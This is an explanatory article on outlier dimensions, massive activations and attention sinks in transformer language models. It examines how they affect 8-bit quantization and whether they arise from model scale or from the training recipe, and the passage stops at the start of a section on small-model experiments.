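# Outlier dimensions and massive activations in language models: how far they depend on scale, and what they mean for interpretability

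## The residual stream and two kinds of extreme value in it

A transformer language model represents each piece of text it processes as a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. In most such models, a handful of these numbers are from about twenty to more than ten thousand times larger than the rest. Researchers call them outlier dimensions or massive activations, depending on the pattern they form. They interfere with quantization, which is storing and multiplying a model's numbers at low precision, for example as 8-bit integers. The largest value in a block of numbers determines the spacing of the integers, so one huge value can cause most of the small ones to be rounded to zero. They also matter for interpretability, the study of how a model computes its output, because researchers long assumed that no single number in the list was special.

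### How a transformer stores and moves information

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width (768 in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B and 5,120 in LLaMA2-13B). The two LLaMA2 models are open models from Meta with 7 and 13 billion parameters, or trained weights. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is always the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Each entry of the vector is a coordinate, also called a channel, hidden dimension or feature dimension.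 Because blocks only add to the stream, a large number added by one block stays until a later block adds its opposite.

Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each block contains several heads, and every head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The head scores the current token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head outputs the average of the values, weighted accordingly.

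Because a head's attention weights must sum to one, the head has to place that weight somewhere even when no token in the context is relevant. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, used this to explain why models direct so much attention at the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean, and named such tokens attention sinks. In one test they ran Llama-2-13B on a book and let it attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens together with the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

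*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of more than 200 studies, uses a stricter definition that requires a sink to receive very high attention and carry little information. In its numerical test, the total attention a token receives from all positions must exceed the average over tokens by a large factor, such as 1,000. Because the attention from each position sums to one, that average is also one, so a factor of 1,000 can identify sinks only in texts of more than 1,000 tokens.

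Feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. They multiply the token's vector by a matrix to expand it, typically to three or four times the width of the stream, apply a nonlinear function, and then use another matrix to bring the result back to the stream's width.

Before either block reads a token's vector, the model normalises it. Most current models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). It divides every coordinate by the vector's root mean square,

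RMS(x) = √(mean of xᵢ² over the d coordinates),

and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, the gain. Apart from the gain, every vector leaves this step with the same length, √d. In the usual design, called pre-norm, the block reads the normalised copy while its output goes into the stream unnormalised. Values in the stream can therefore become very large even though no block ever reads them at full size.

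For example, if one coordinate of a vector of width 4,096 is 2,000 and the others are around 0.2, the root mean square is almost exactly 2,000/64, or 31.25. Dividing by it reduces the large coordinate to 64 and the others to around 0.006. In an ordinary token, with every coordinate around 0.2, the same step would bring them all to around 1. The one large value therefore removes almost all of the other coordinates' contribution to the next block's input.

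None of this appears to favour one coordinate over another. Every block reads the stream through a learned matrix and writes to it through another, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore wrote that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that directions carry information and the individual axes have no special role. A large feature should then spread over all the axes. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) puts the expected share of each coordinate at about 1/√d of the feature's size, where d is the width of the stream, or one sixty-fourth at width 4,096.

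### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Trained models differ from that in two ways. The table below shows a fragment of a residual stream, with tokens as rows and four of the several thousand coordinates as columns. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports the value of −1,211 for coordinate 4743 at the first token of LLaMA2-13B. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

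| Token | Ordinary coordinate | Ordinary coordinate | Outlier dimension | Coordinate 4743 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 0.3 | −0.5 | 7.1 | **−1,211** |
| is | −0.2 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| warm | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.9 | −0.3 |
| . | −0.4 | −0.3 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7.5 | −0.2 |

The third column is an outlier dimension, a coordinate that is unusually large at many tokens and in many layers. The standard definition comes from Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), whose quantization paper, *LLM.int8()*, calls these coordinates "outlier features". A coordinate qualifies if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. These cut-offs suit quantization and the particular models they studied. They chose a magnitude of 6 because handling every coordinate above it at higher precision was enough to stop quantization from reducing accuracy.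 They set the two percentages so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier.

The entry in bold is a massive activation, a single value at one token and one coordinate. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) give what they describe as a loose definition: a magnitude above 100 that is also at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output. In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest values in a middle layer were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. They were in two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B had two massive activations, 1,264 and 781, both at the first token, and its third-largest value was 51. Sizes differ widely between models and do not simply increase with parameter count. Raman and colleagues list about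 300 for LLaMA3.1-8B and about 9,000 for the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether outlier dimensions and massive activations are the same thing by applying the criteria of Dettmers and colleagues to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They also required a coordinate to meet the criteria on more than 90 of 100 text sequences. They found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which carried massive activations.

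Part of that result follows from the definitions. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, 6% is about 246 tokens, so a coordinate that is huge at one or two tokens and ordinary elsewhere cannot meet the threshold. But the massive-activation coordinates could also have been moderately large at hundreds of other tokens, and the test shows that they are not, at least by this threshold. The evidence covers two models from one family. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) provides some support of a different kind. It looked only at the last layer of eight models and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 text fragments fell among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. It found between 4 and 38 such coordinates per model, and no massive activations in that layer.

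Attention sinks are a third phenomenon, which concerns attention weights rather than the size of any coordinate. Sinks and massive activations often fall on the same tokens, so some authors treat them as one phenomenon. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change to the normalisation can suppress massive activations while the sinks remain. *Mind the Spike* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, notes that the relationship between sinks and massive activations depends on how one identifies massive activations.

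### Measures that do not agree

Researchers have measured these extremes in at least four ways, and much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from comparing results based on different measures.

A fixed threshold is the simplest rule, but the count also depends on the rule's other conditions and on where one measures. Elhage and colleagues borrowed the magnitude threshold of 6 in 2023 but counted any coordinate that ever exceeded it in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. They found 20 to 60 such coordinates, out of 1,280, in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. Dettmers and colleagues, using a stricter rule, found one in a model of roughly similar size. Elhage and colleagues also measured in the residual stream itself, while Dettmers and colleagues measured at the inputs to the weight matrices, most of which a pre-norm model has already normalised. The measurement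 point matters because normalisation can create outlier dimensions. Raman and colleagues used yet another rule, which counts a coordinate if its mean lies four standard deviations above the overall mean and its value varies little across tokens. They saw the number of outlier coordinates in LLaMA-13B rise sharply between the input and the output of the first normalisation step, and they traced the increase to the learned gains.

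The max-to-median ratio measures outliers without an absolute cut-off. It is each token's largest coordinate magnitude divided by its median coordinate magnitude, averaged over tokens. He, Noci and colleagues (2024) use it in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* because differences in relative size harm quantization, whatever the overall scale. Dividing a whole vector by its root mean square doesn't change the ratio, but learned gains can.

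The remaining two measures are both called kurtosis. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Elhage and colleagues compute it over each token's d coordinates and average the results across many tokens. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the coordinates would look like draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the kurtosis would be 3. A higher value indicates a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out, since the features could themselves be Gaussian.

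He and colleagues first collapse the tokens. For each coordinate j they compute sⱼ, its root-mean-square size over all tokens, and then take

kurtosis = mean(sⱼ⁴) / (mean(sⱼ²))²,

with both means over the d coordinates. This runs from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to d, when a single coordinate dominates. A value of 3 has no special meaning on this scale.

Two hypothetical cases illustrate how much the measures can differ. Both use a sequence of 4,096 tokens in a model of width 4,096, with ordinary entries drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2. In the first case, one coordinate equals 8 at every token, which makes it a pure outlier dimension. In the second, the only unusual entry is a value of 2,000 at the first token, which is a pure massive activation.

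| Measure in the residual stream | Coordinate of 8 at every token | One value of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates above 6 at 6% of tokens or more | 1 | 0 |
| Coordinates above 6 at any token | 1 | 1 |
| Massive activations | 0 | 1 |
| Max-to-median ratio, mean over tokens | about 59 | about 9 |
| Kurtosis over one token's coordinates, mean over tokens | about 325 | about 4 |
| Kurtosis over coordinates' root-mean-square sizes | about 324 | about 3,000 |

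The two kurtosis measures are nearly equal for the outlier dimension. For the massive activation, the first is barely above its Gaussian baseline and the second is near its ceiling. The first is low because averaging over tokens dilutes the single extreme token; in a sequence of only 128 tokens, it would be about 35 instead of 4. The second depends on where in the layer it is computed. Just after RMSNorm, ignoring the gain, it would drop from 3,000 to about 1, because normalisation cuts the value of 2,000 to 64 and the other 4,095 tokens then outweigh it. A report that "kurtosis fell" may therefore mean that outlier dimensions shrank, that massive activations vanished, or that someone measured at another point in the layer. Researchers also keep introducing new measures. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one based on entropy,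 which ranges from 0 to the logarithm of the width.

### Three views of where the extremes come from

The first view is that they are an effect of scale. Dettmers and colleagues reported that outlier dimensions spread to every layer once models reach about 6.7 billion parameters. The second view, which He and colleagues develop, is that they result from the choice of architecture and optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), and that a different choice would largely prevent them. The third view, from Sun and colleagues (2024), is that the model learns massive activations in training to serve as a constant term that attention needs and the standard architecture does not otherwise supply.

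The first view is about outlier dimensions and the third is about massive activations, while the measures behind the second respond to both. The views can therefore all be partly right, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against another. The claim that these extremes appear only in larger models also needs to be tested separately for each phenomenon and each measure. Even by the criteria behind the scale view, a model with 125 million parameters has one outlier dimension.

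## The view that outlier dimensions emerge at a threshold of model size

The claim that outlier dimensions depend on scale came from work on reducing the memory that large models need. A model with 175 billion parameters takes up about 350 gigabytes when each parameter is a 16-bit number, and 8-bit integers would halve that. The 8-bit methods available for transformers in 2022 reduced accuracy, and researchers had studied them only in models with fewer than 350 million parameters. Dettmers and colleagues developed LLM.int8() to make 8-bit arithmetic work at any model size then available, and they studied outliers because outliers prevented this.

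Other researchers had found outlier dimensions before Dettmers and colleagues did. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) credits Bondarenko and colleagues (2021) with the first systematic analysis, which showed that a few coordinates can dominate a transformer's activations and ruin simple 8-bit rounding. The 2026 study reproduces this failure in BERT-base, a text-encoding model with only about 110 million parameters. Dettmers and colleagues added a claim about how the outliers change as models grow.

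### How one large value spoils 8-bit rounding

The most common way to turn ordinary numbers into 8-bit integers is absolute-maximum quantization, or absmax. It takes a set of numbers x, finds the largest magnitude among them, and computes

s = 127 / max|x|.

It then multiplies every number by s and rounds to the nearest integer, which gives integers from −127 to 127. Dividing these integers by s approximately recovers the original numbers. The recoverable values are evenly spaced, max|x|/127 apart.

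In a 2022 blog post about the work, Tim Dettmers uses a row of ten values, one of them −67, to show how an outlier affects this spacing.

| Original value | Recovered when the row lacks −67 | Recovered when the row contains −67 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
| −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| −0.29 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| −2.11 | −2.11 | −2.11 |
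| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| −67.00 | – | −67.00 |

Without the outlier, the largest magnitude is 2.11 and the gap between levels is about 0.017, so at two decimal places two values change by 0.01 and the rest stay the same. With the outlier, the gap is 67/127, or about 0.53. Values within half a gap of zero round to zero, and the nine ordinary values end up on only four levels. Their average error rises from about 0.003 to about 0.14. Every layer adds such errors, and Dettmers writes that after a few layers only noise remains.

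The usual remedy is to use more scaling constants, so that an extreme value coarsens only the numbers that share its constant. A layer multiplies a matrix X, with one row per token and one column per coordinate, by a weight matrix W. For token i and output j, the product is the sum over coordinates h of X(i,h)·W(h,j). Vector-wise quantization gives each row of X its own constant aᵢ and each column of W its own constant bⱼ. Neither constant depends on h, so both factor out of the sum, and the computer can add up the products of integers and then divide the total by aᵢbⱼ.

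Vector-wise scaling limits the damage from an unusual token to that token's row. It does little against an outlier dimension, which is a column of X, because most rows then contain a large value such as −67. A separate constant for each column of X would isolate the outlier, but that constant would depend on h and could not be factored out of the sum. A later method, SmoothQuant, avoids this problem by dividing each column of X by a factor and multiplying the matching row of W by the same factor before rounding, as *SmoothQuant+* (2023) explains.

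LLM.int8() splits the sum instead. Let O be the set of coordinates in which at least one value in the current input exceeds a magnitude of 6. Then

XW ≈ (sum over h in O, in 16-bit numbers) + (sum over all other h, in 8-bit integers, divided by aᵢbⱼ).

For models of up to 13 billion parameters, O had at most seven members, so more than 99.9% of the values still went through 8-bit arithmetic, and the 16-bit part added about 0.1% to memory use. The method cut the memory use of the open model BLOOM-176B by a factor of 1.96. Hugging Face, which built the method into its widely used model library, reports in *A Gentle Introduction to 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for transformers at scale* (2022) that this model ran 15% to 23% slower than in 16-bit form. The library's current *bitsandbytes* documentation page still recommends 6 as the default threshold and adds that small or fine-tuned models may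 need a lower one.

### Outliers in ten models

To analyze scale, Dettmers and colleagues used the stricter rule from the previous section (a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of tokens). They tuned this rule to leave one outlier in their smallest model, so that count is not a finding. The next most common candidate in that model appeared in only one layer. The paper's text gives the model 125 million parameters. In the appendix, however, the model with a single outlier is the smallest GPT-2, listed at 117 million, and its outlier falls exactly on the layer and token cut-offs.

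The choice of text also affects the count. *The case for 4-bit precision* (2022), a follow-up by Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, notes that outliers depend partly on the input.

The team applied the rule to ten models: four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, five models that Meta trained with its fairseq software, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. They chose models from different software frameworks to rule out a bug in one framework as the cause of the outliers. The table groups the results by model family and gives perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. The last column gives the median value of each model's most common outlier.

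| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
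| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

In the best-known result, the share of affected layers rises from 65% to 100% between 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and the share of affected tokens rises from 35% to 75%. These figures are from the main text; the appendix gives 62% and 28% for the 6-billion model. Dettmers and colleagues call this change a phase shift, by analogy with the way a small drop in temperature can freeze water.

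The 6.7-billion-parameter model, which is above the shift, produces about 150,000 outliers in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in 6 of its 4,096 coordinates. These six cannot all be large at every token in every layer. Even counting only one input per layer, they have about 393,000 positions across the 2,048 tokens and 32 layers, so the outliers fill at most 38% of those positions.

The team then tested whether the model needs these coordinates by setting them to zero. To measure the effect on attention, they did this separately in each layer, just before the model computes queries, keys and values, so that errors could not build up across layers. The largest attention weight fell on average from about 40% to about 20%. When they let the change carry through the whole network, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, which would take a model from 13.3 to between about 93 and 146. Zeroing seven randomly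 chosen coordinates instead raised perplexity by 0.1% and lowered the largest attention weight by at most 0.3%. This control matches the number of coordinates removed but not the size of their values, so it shows that the outlier coordinates matter far more than typical ones but doesn't show what they do.

### Where 8-bit arithmetic fails

The next table gives the perplexity of the five fairseq models on C4 under several forms of rounding. The "shifted range" method, also called zero-point quantization, maps the interval between the smallest and largest values onto all the available integers, instead of using a range symmetric around zero.

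| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization (32-bit) | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one constant per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Shifted range, one constant per matrix | 56.66 | 16.24 | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
| Absmax, vector-wise | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() (absmax, vector-wise, with 16-bit split) | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

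With simple 8-bit rounding, the 13-billion-parameter model predicts text worse than the 6.7-billion one. LLM.int8() fully restores the larger model's advantage. Shifting the quantization range helps because most outliers keep one sign. In the 6.7-billion model all six do, yet absmax still reserves half of its integers for the opposite sign, which has no large values.

Dettmers and colleagues also tested OPT, Meta's family of open models with up to 175 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Vector-wise rounding began to reduce accuracy at 6.7 billion parameters, and accuracy fell to the level of random guessing as the models grew. LLM.int8() kept the accuracy of the 16-bit models at every size. They concluded that the phase shift and the failure of ordinary quantization happen at the same model size.

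The perplexities fit that conclusion less well than the OPT results do. Vector-wise rounding raises perplexity by 5.7% at 1.3 billion parameters, 6.2% at 6.7 billion, and 32% at 13 billion. Between 6.7 and 13 billion, the shares of affected layers and tokens barely change, but the median outlier grows from 40 to 58 in magnitude. Outliers in every layer are therefore not enough to make 8-bit arithmetic fail, and their size matters at least as much. Dettmers and colleagues attribute the failure at 13 billion to growing magnitudes and accumulated errors.

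The results for the smallest model are also evidence against a simple threshold. At 125 million parameters, vector-wise rounding raises perplexity by 40%, more than at 13 billion, and adding the 16-bit split removes nearly all of that increase. So large values in a few coordinates already caused serious damage in a model about one-fiftieth the size of the supposed threshold. Coarse rounding of the weights must also have hurt this model, because in a variant with a single constant for the whole weight matrix, the split lowered perplexity only from 30.93 to 30.76.

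### Two types of transformer

In his blog post, Dettmers went well beyond quantization, writing that there are "two types of transformers", one on each side of 6.7 billion parameters, and that researchers should not generalise from one to the other.

By his account, layers increasingly share the same outlier coordinate as models grow. He reports that even a model with 125 million parameters has outliers, but only in the inputs to the attention projections. Between 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, they also appear in other parts of the layer, but their coordinate can vary between layers and between batches of text. About 60% of layers use the same coordinate at 2.7 to 6 billion parameters, and all of them do at 6.7 billion. Every layer then receives a very large value with a predictable sign in a predictable place, and the zeroing experiment suggests that the model depends on it.

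If so, the change should affect everything else in the network, and Dettmers lists several ways he believes it does. Attention becomes so concentrated that almost all tokens receive no weight. The feed-forward blocks come to use nearly all of their weights, so researchers can remove well under 5% of them without severe harm, compared with about 30% in smaller language transformers. A researcher who studies attention patterns, pruning or internal representations in a 1.3-billion-parameter model would then be studying a different kind of system from the large models people use. This warning also applied to Dettmers's own work at Meta, where he had used a baseline of exactly that size.

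He also offered an explanation of what the outliers are for, which he described as more speculative than the paper. In his view, a transformer computes features that describe the input while removing noisy or irrelevant ones, so that later layers have fewer conflicting signals. He suggested that the outlier dimensions are used to remove these features.

In his example, each token has four coordinates, and the third is the outlier. The layer multiplies the token (0, 1, −60, 4) by a 4-by-4 weight matrix whose third row is (1, −1, −1, 1) and whose other entries are all −1. The first output is 0·(−1) + 1·(−1) + (−60)·1 + 4·(−1) = −65. The second is 0·(−1) + 1·(−1) + (−60)·(−1) + 4·(−1) = 55. The third is also 55, and the fourth is −65. Softmax turns these into 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which removes the first and fourth features. The weights in the third row determine which features remain, and the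 ordinary coordinates are too small to change the outcome. A layer can filter features this way only if its weights are set for the coordinate where the large value will appear, which would explain why layers benefit from using the same coordinate.

The mechanism works as arithmetic, and the fall in the largest attention weight when the outliers are set to zero is consistent with it. But the outlier has the same sign and roughly the same size at each of the example's four tokens, so the same two features disappear at all of them, whatever the context. Dettmers presents no experiment showing that the removed features are noise. He also groups the observations about concentrated attention and dense feed-forward blocks with findings that were too hard to verify robustly for the paper. The evidence for two types of transformer therefore comes mainly from the published measurements of outliers.

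Other researchers nevertheless treated the threshold as a general fact about large models. *SmoothQuant+*, for instance, states without qualification that systematic outliers appear when a model exceeds 6.7 billion parameters.

### Is the threshold really at 6.7 billion?

Dettmers and colleagues qualified the idea of a sudden change. When they plotted the number of affected layers and tokens against perplexity instead of parameter count, it rose smoothly and exponentially as perplexity fell. The number of outlier dimensions also followed perplexity more consistently than it followed size. They inferred that size is only one of several factors, along with the amount and quality of the training data. On this reading, 6.7 billion parameters is the size at which models trained in a certain way in 2021 became good enough at prediction for outliers to become widespread.

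The table of ten models only partly supports this reading. When the models are ordered by perplexity, the number of outlier dimensions never falls, running 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7. When they are ordered by size, it falls once, from 4 in the fairseq model with 1.3 billion parameters to 2 in the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion. The evidence that perplexity predicts the count better than size does therefore comes from a single pair of models, which also differ in training data and software.

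The share of layers affected still jumps when plotted against perplexity. It rises from 62% to 100% as perplexity falls from 13.8 to 13.3, which is half of the total rise in about a fortieth of the total perplexity range. A steep exponential curve might still pass close to these points, but ten models are too few to distinguish it from a jump.

A more serious problem is that the models on either side of the jump come from different developers. The 6-billion-parameter model is EleutherAI's GPT-J, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one is a fairseq model trained by Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues. They differ in much more than size, according to the *GPT-J 6B* model card and *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021).

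| | GPT-J | Fairseq 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 32 |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| How the model encodes token positions | Rotary | Sinusoidal |
| Training text | The Pile, 825 GB | Six English datasets, 453 GB |
| Tokens seen in training | 402 billion | 300 billion |

Their layers also have different structures. GPT-J computes its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, rather than in the standard order of one after the other, and adds both results to the residual stream. The later *GPT NeoX 20B* has the same design. The two models differ less in size. Their residual streams have the same width, and the larger model has four more layers. The comparison doesn't show that those four layers caused the jump, and any of the other differences might have.

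Comparisons at similar sizes suggest that the training recipe matters a great deal. The smallest GPT-2 and the smallest fairseq model are nearly equal in size, but the most common outlier has a median magnitude of 7 in GPT-2 and 23 in the fairseq model. In GPT-J, which has almost fifty times as many parameters as the fairseq model, the median is only 17. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, later trained models of up to 52 billion parameters that lose almost no performance under 8-bit rounding, a result that size alone cannot explain.

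The fairest test of scale uses the fairseq models alone, because Artetxe and colleagues trained them on the same data for the same number of tokens, adjusting only the batch size and learning rate to model size. The results for these models partly support the scale view. The number of outlier dimensions rises steadily from 2 to 7 as the models grow. Between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rises from 52% to 100%, the share of affected tokens from 18% to 75%, and the median magnitude from 16 to 40.

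But the parameter count grows two and a half times over the range where the change occurred, and there is no fairseq model in between, so we can't tell from these data whether the change was sudden. The outliers also did not grow steadily with model size before it. The 2.7-billion-parameter model has smaller outliers than the 1.3-billion-parameter model, in fewer layers and at fewer tokens. With one training run at each size, this dip could be chance, and so could part of the jump that follows it.

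The fixed cut-off of 6 is also easier to meet in wider models. Before any learned gains are applied, normalisation gives a vector of width d a squared length of d, so a coordinate with a magnitude of 6 accounts for 36/d of the squared length. That share is 4.7% in the smallest fairseq model, which has a width of 768, but only 0.7% in the largest, which has a width of 5,120. A wider model can therefore meet the criterion with less of the vector's squared length concentrated in one coordinate. This may inflate the growth in the number of outliers, but it cannot explain the gap between GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter fairseq model, which have the same width.

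Small models also have outlier dimensions, since the 125-million-parameter fairseq model has them and *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes them in a model with 12 million parameters. Small and large fairseq models still differ in how many layers share the outliers and how large the outliers are, but this difference has been shown in one family of models, and the model size at which it appears is known only roughly.

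### Extrapolating from small models

Dettmers thought researchers should keep using small models, which are far cheaper to train. Because he thought outliers grow smoothly as perplexity falls, he proposed using small models to predict what happens beyond the threshold. To test a new architecture or interpretation method, a researcher would train models with, say, 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and measure the outliers and the performance of the architecture or method in each. If performance changed with the outliers in a regular way, the researcher could estimate performance in a model where outliers reach every layer. Dettmers said this takes effort and is complicated, but is better than hoping that a result will carry over.

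The fairseq data allow a rough check of the first step because they include two of his three suggested sizes. An exponential curve in perplexity, fitted to the models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, predicts about 5 outlier dimensions at 13 billion parameters, but the actual number is 7. It predicts that 74% of layers are affected at 2.7 billion, but the actual share is 52%. It predicts a median magnitude of about 20 at 13 billion, but the measured value is 58. The prediction for magnitude is the least accurate because magnitude falls slightly over the small sizes and then rises steeply.

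Two models are weak evidence for any curve, and a third might improve the fit. Still, the proposal depends on outliers changing in the same direction in small models as in large ones. In this family, the number of outlier dimensions changes in the same direction, but their size, which matters most for quantization, does not.

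## The view that outlier dimensions come from the training recipe

Results from the fairseq models suggest that outliers grow with model size when the training recipe stays the same, but they don't show whether a different recipe would have prevented outliers at every size. To test the recipe's effect directly, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere varied it while holding model size fixed.

### One model size, several recipes

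They trained models with 6 billion parameters from scratch, all with the same architecture, for up to 75,000 steps, or about 39 billion tokens. Four settings differed between runs:

- Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, had a strength of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1.
- Dropout, which sets random entries of each block's output to zero during training, had a rate between 0 and 0.8.
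- Gradient clipping, which caps the overall size of the gradient, was on or off.
- The 16-bit number format was fp16 or bf16. An fp16 number has 5 bits for its exponent and a bf16 number has 8, so bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes, less precisely.

They then rounded weights and activations to 8-bit integers with the vector-wise method and measured the average relative loss in performance on eight sets of test questions. Without gradient clipping, a model trained with a weight decay of 0.1 lost 0.09%, and one trained with 0.001 lost 1.36%. Clipping offset some of the harm from low weight decay. Higher dropout and fp16 each increased the loss, and a model trained in fp16 with a weight decay of 0.01 lost 1.73%. Before rounding, all the models performed about equally well except the one with a dropout rate of 0.8, so the recipes that led to larger losses had not simply produced worse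 models.

These losses are small, and each comes from a single training run. One of the eight test sets has only 100 questions, so one answer changes its score by a point. The activations are firmer evidence. In a middle layer that Ahmadian and colleagues use as an example, the rounding error at the input to attention was 6.9 times as large in the fp16 model as in the bf16 model.

They also counted outlier dimensions, with help from Dettmers in reproducing the rule. With a magnitude cut-off of 6, they found none in any of the 6-billion-parameter variants, although GPT-J, which is the same size, has six. They then lowered the cut-off to 4.2, the value that left exactly one outlier in their fully trained 410-million-parameter model. The variant with fp16 and a weight decay of 0.01 then had six outlier dimensions, which affected about two thirds of its layers and tokens, while every other variant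 had none. This difference between variants of the same size and architecture is the study's clearest evidence for the recipe view.

The team trained larger models only with the recipe whose models had quantized best: weight decay of 0.1, no dropout, gradient clipping and bf16. The table gives the larger models' average scores.

| Parameters | Score in 16-bit | Score in 8-bit | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
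| 410M | 59.36 | 58.85 | −0.9% |
| 6B | 72.67 | 72.18 | −0.7% |
| 13B | 72.83 | 72.59 | −0.3% |
| 52B | 77.31 | 77.39 | +0.1% |

According to the paper's text, the 52-billion-parameter model lost about a quarter of a percent, while these scores show a tiny gain. Either change is small compared with that of OPT-66B, the OPT model closest in size, which lost about 42% on three of the same tasks. Under this recipe, 8-bit rounding does less damage as the model grows, the opposite of the trend in OPT.

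### OPT, BLOOM and the models that followed

A comparison of two existing models already supported this view. OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B are almost the same size, but OPT-175B needs special treatment of its outliers, while simple 8-bit rounding degrades BLOOM-176B relatively little. Meta trained OPT in fp16 and BLOOM's developers used bf16, which is consistent with the 6-billion-parameter experiments. The two models also differ in architecture, training data and infrastructure, so the comparison shows that size alone isn't enough to cause outliers that need special treatment, but it doesn't identify the actual cause.

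Later models look more like BLOOM. In *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024) applied plain vector-wise 8-bit rounding to six models: OPT-6.7B, the 7- or 8-billion-parameter model from each of three Llama generations, Mistral 7B, and Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Command-R. Only OPT-6.7B performed worse because of its outliers. It also had the largest peak activations of the six, and the peaks were smaller in each successive Llama generation. All six models still had one or two main outlier dimensions and a few minor ones.

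Paglieri and colleagues suspect that fp16 was the main cause of OPT's extreme values, since the other five models in their comparison used bf16 for training. This is a guess, because the models also differed in many other ways. The number format cannot be the whole explanation, because the bf16 models still have outlier dimensions, and a different architecture can keep outliers small even in fp16, as the experiments below with a 125-million-parameter model show.

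Outliers also remain a practical problem. *OffQ* (2026), a 4-bit quantization method, is motivated by the rounding errors they cause. The improvement since OPT is clearest at 8 bits, where the levels are about 18 times closer together than at 4 bits.

### Outliers at 130 million parameters

He et al. produced outliers in a small model and then removed them by changing the training recipe, as should be possible if the recipe causes them. Most of their experiments used a six-layer transformer with a width of 768 and about 130 million parameters. They measured kurtosis, which has a minimum of 1, over the coordinates' root-mean-square sizes.

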